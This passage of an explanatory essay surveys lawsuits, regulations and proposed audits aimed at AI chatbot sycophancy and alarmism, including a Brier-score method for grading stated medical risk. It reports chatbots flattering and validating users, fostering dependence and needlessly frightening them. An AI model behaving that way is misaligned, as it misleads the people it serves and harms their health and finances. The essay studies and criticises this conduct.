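Larger companies have more to lose, and American juries have begun to hold them responsible for harm to children. *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming children who used their services. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. These cases were about social media, but lawyers can make similar arguments about chatbots.

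Regulators have mostly concentrated on the same harms:

- In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement.
- In December 2025 dozens of US attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".
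- California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue.
- The European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive AI techniques since February 2025, if they distort people's behavior in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

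These measures mainly target validation, dependence and harm to children. Only the European ban is worded broadly enough to cover alarmism equally. It might apply to a chatbot that frightened people into buying a bogus treatment, but probably not to one that sent them to the doctor for a sore throat. California's reminders wouldn't affect the calf question, because it takes only a couple of minutes to ask and answer.

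Alarmism attracts little legal attention because it usually does a little harm to each of many people. In the earlier illustration based on ChatGPT Health's error rates, 583 of 1,000 people were needlessly advised to see a doctor. If each visit cost $150, they would lose about $87,000 in total, but no one would lose enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. One of the five people whose emergency was missed might lose enough to hire one.

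### The dispute over remedies

Many critics doubt that AI companies will reduce sycophancy, because it makes them money. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) lists remedies such as recalling dangerous chatbots, notifying users who received harmful answers, and bringing in independent auditors. It also proposes separating safety decisions from revenue decisions, and not rewarding executives for sycophantic designs that retain users. It says companies are unlikely to adopt these measures voluntarily, because the measures may conflict with how they make money.

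Goedecke reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the industry with builders who skip safety steps to save money. He expected OpenAI to follow if Grok's flirtatious companions proved profitable, regardless of how its employees felt, so he favors regulation.

Companies have sometimes acted against their own usage figures. OpenAI withdrew HH, and Anthropic trained Claude to be less sycophantic. But OpenAI acted only after a public outcry, and users are unlikely to protest a slant they don't notice.

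Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) suggests asking each company whether it has compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions, and whether the sycophantic ones brought in more users or more paying customers. A regulator could demand the results of any such tests, which would be much better evidence about the incentive than anything a company has published.

Other critics worry that rules will produce more warnings without making anyone safer. Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosures usually fail, because people don't read them or can't use what they read. If regulators require a warning with every medical answer, a user with a blood clot sees the same text as one with a sore throat, and both soon learn to skip it. More detail may not help either, as Zhou and colleagues found with their warning cards.

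A rule that penalizes only missed dangers has a similar weakness, because a company can comply by warning everybody. An auditor could avoid this with the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. The auditor would give an assistant past cases, record the chance of danger it states for each, and square the gap between that number and what happened (1 if the danger was real, 0 if it wasn't). When the true chance is p and the assistant states q, the average penalty is:

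p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

The penalty is smallest when the assistant's stated risk, q, equals the true risk, p, so either exaggerating the risk or playing it down raises the company's penalty. For the calf, where p is 0.10, the penalty is 0.090 if the assistant gives the right figure, 0.096 if it says 2 in 100 and 0.100 if it says 20 in 100.

However, the score covers only the number, not the framing or advice around it. An auditor would also have to ask people what probability they thought they had been given and what they planned to do about it.
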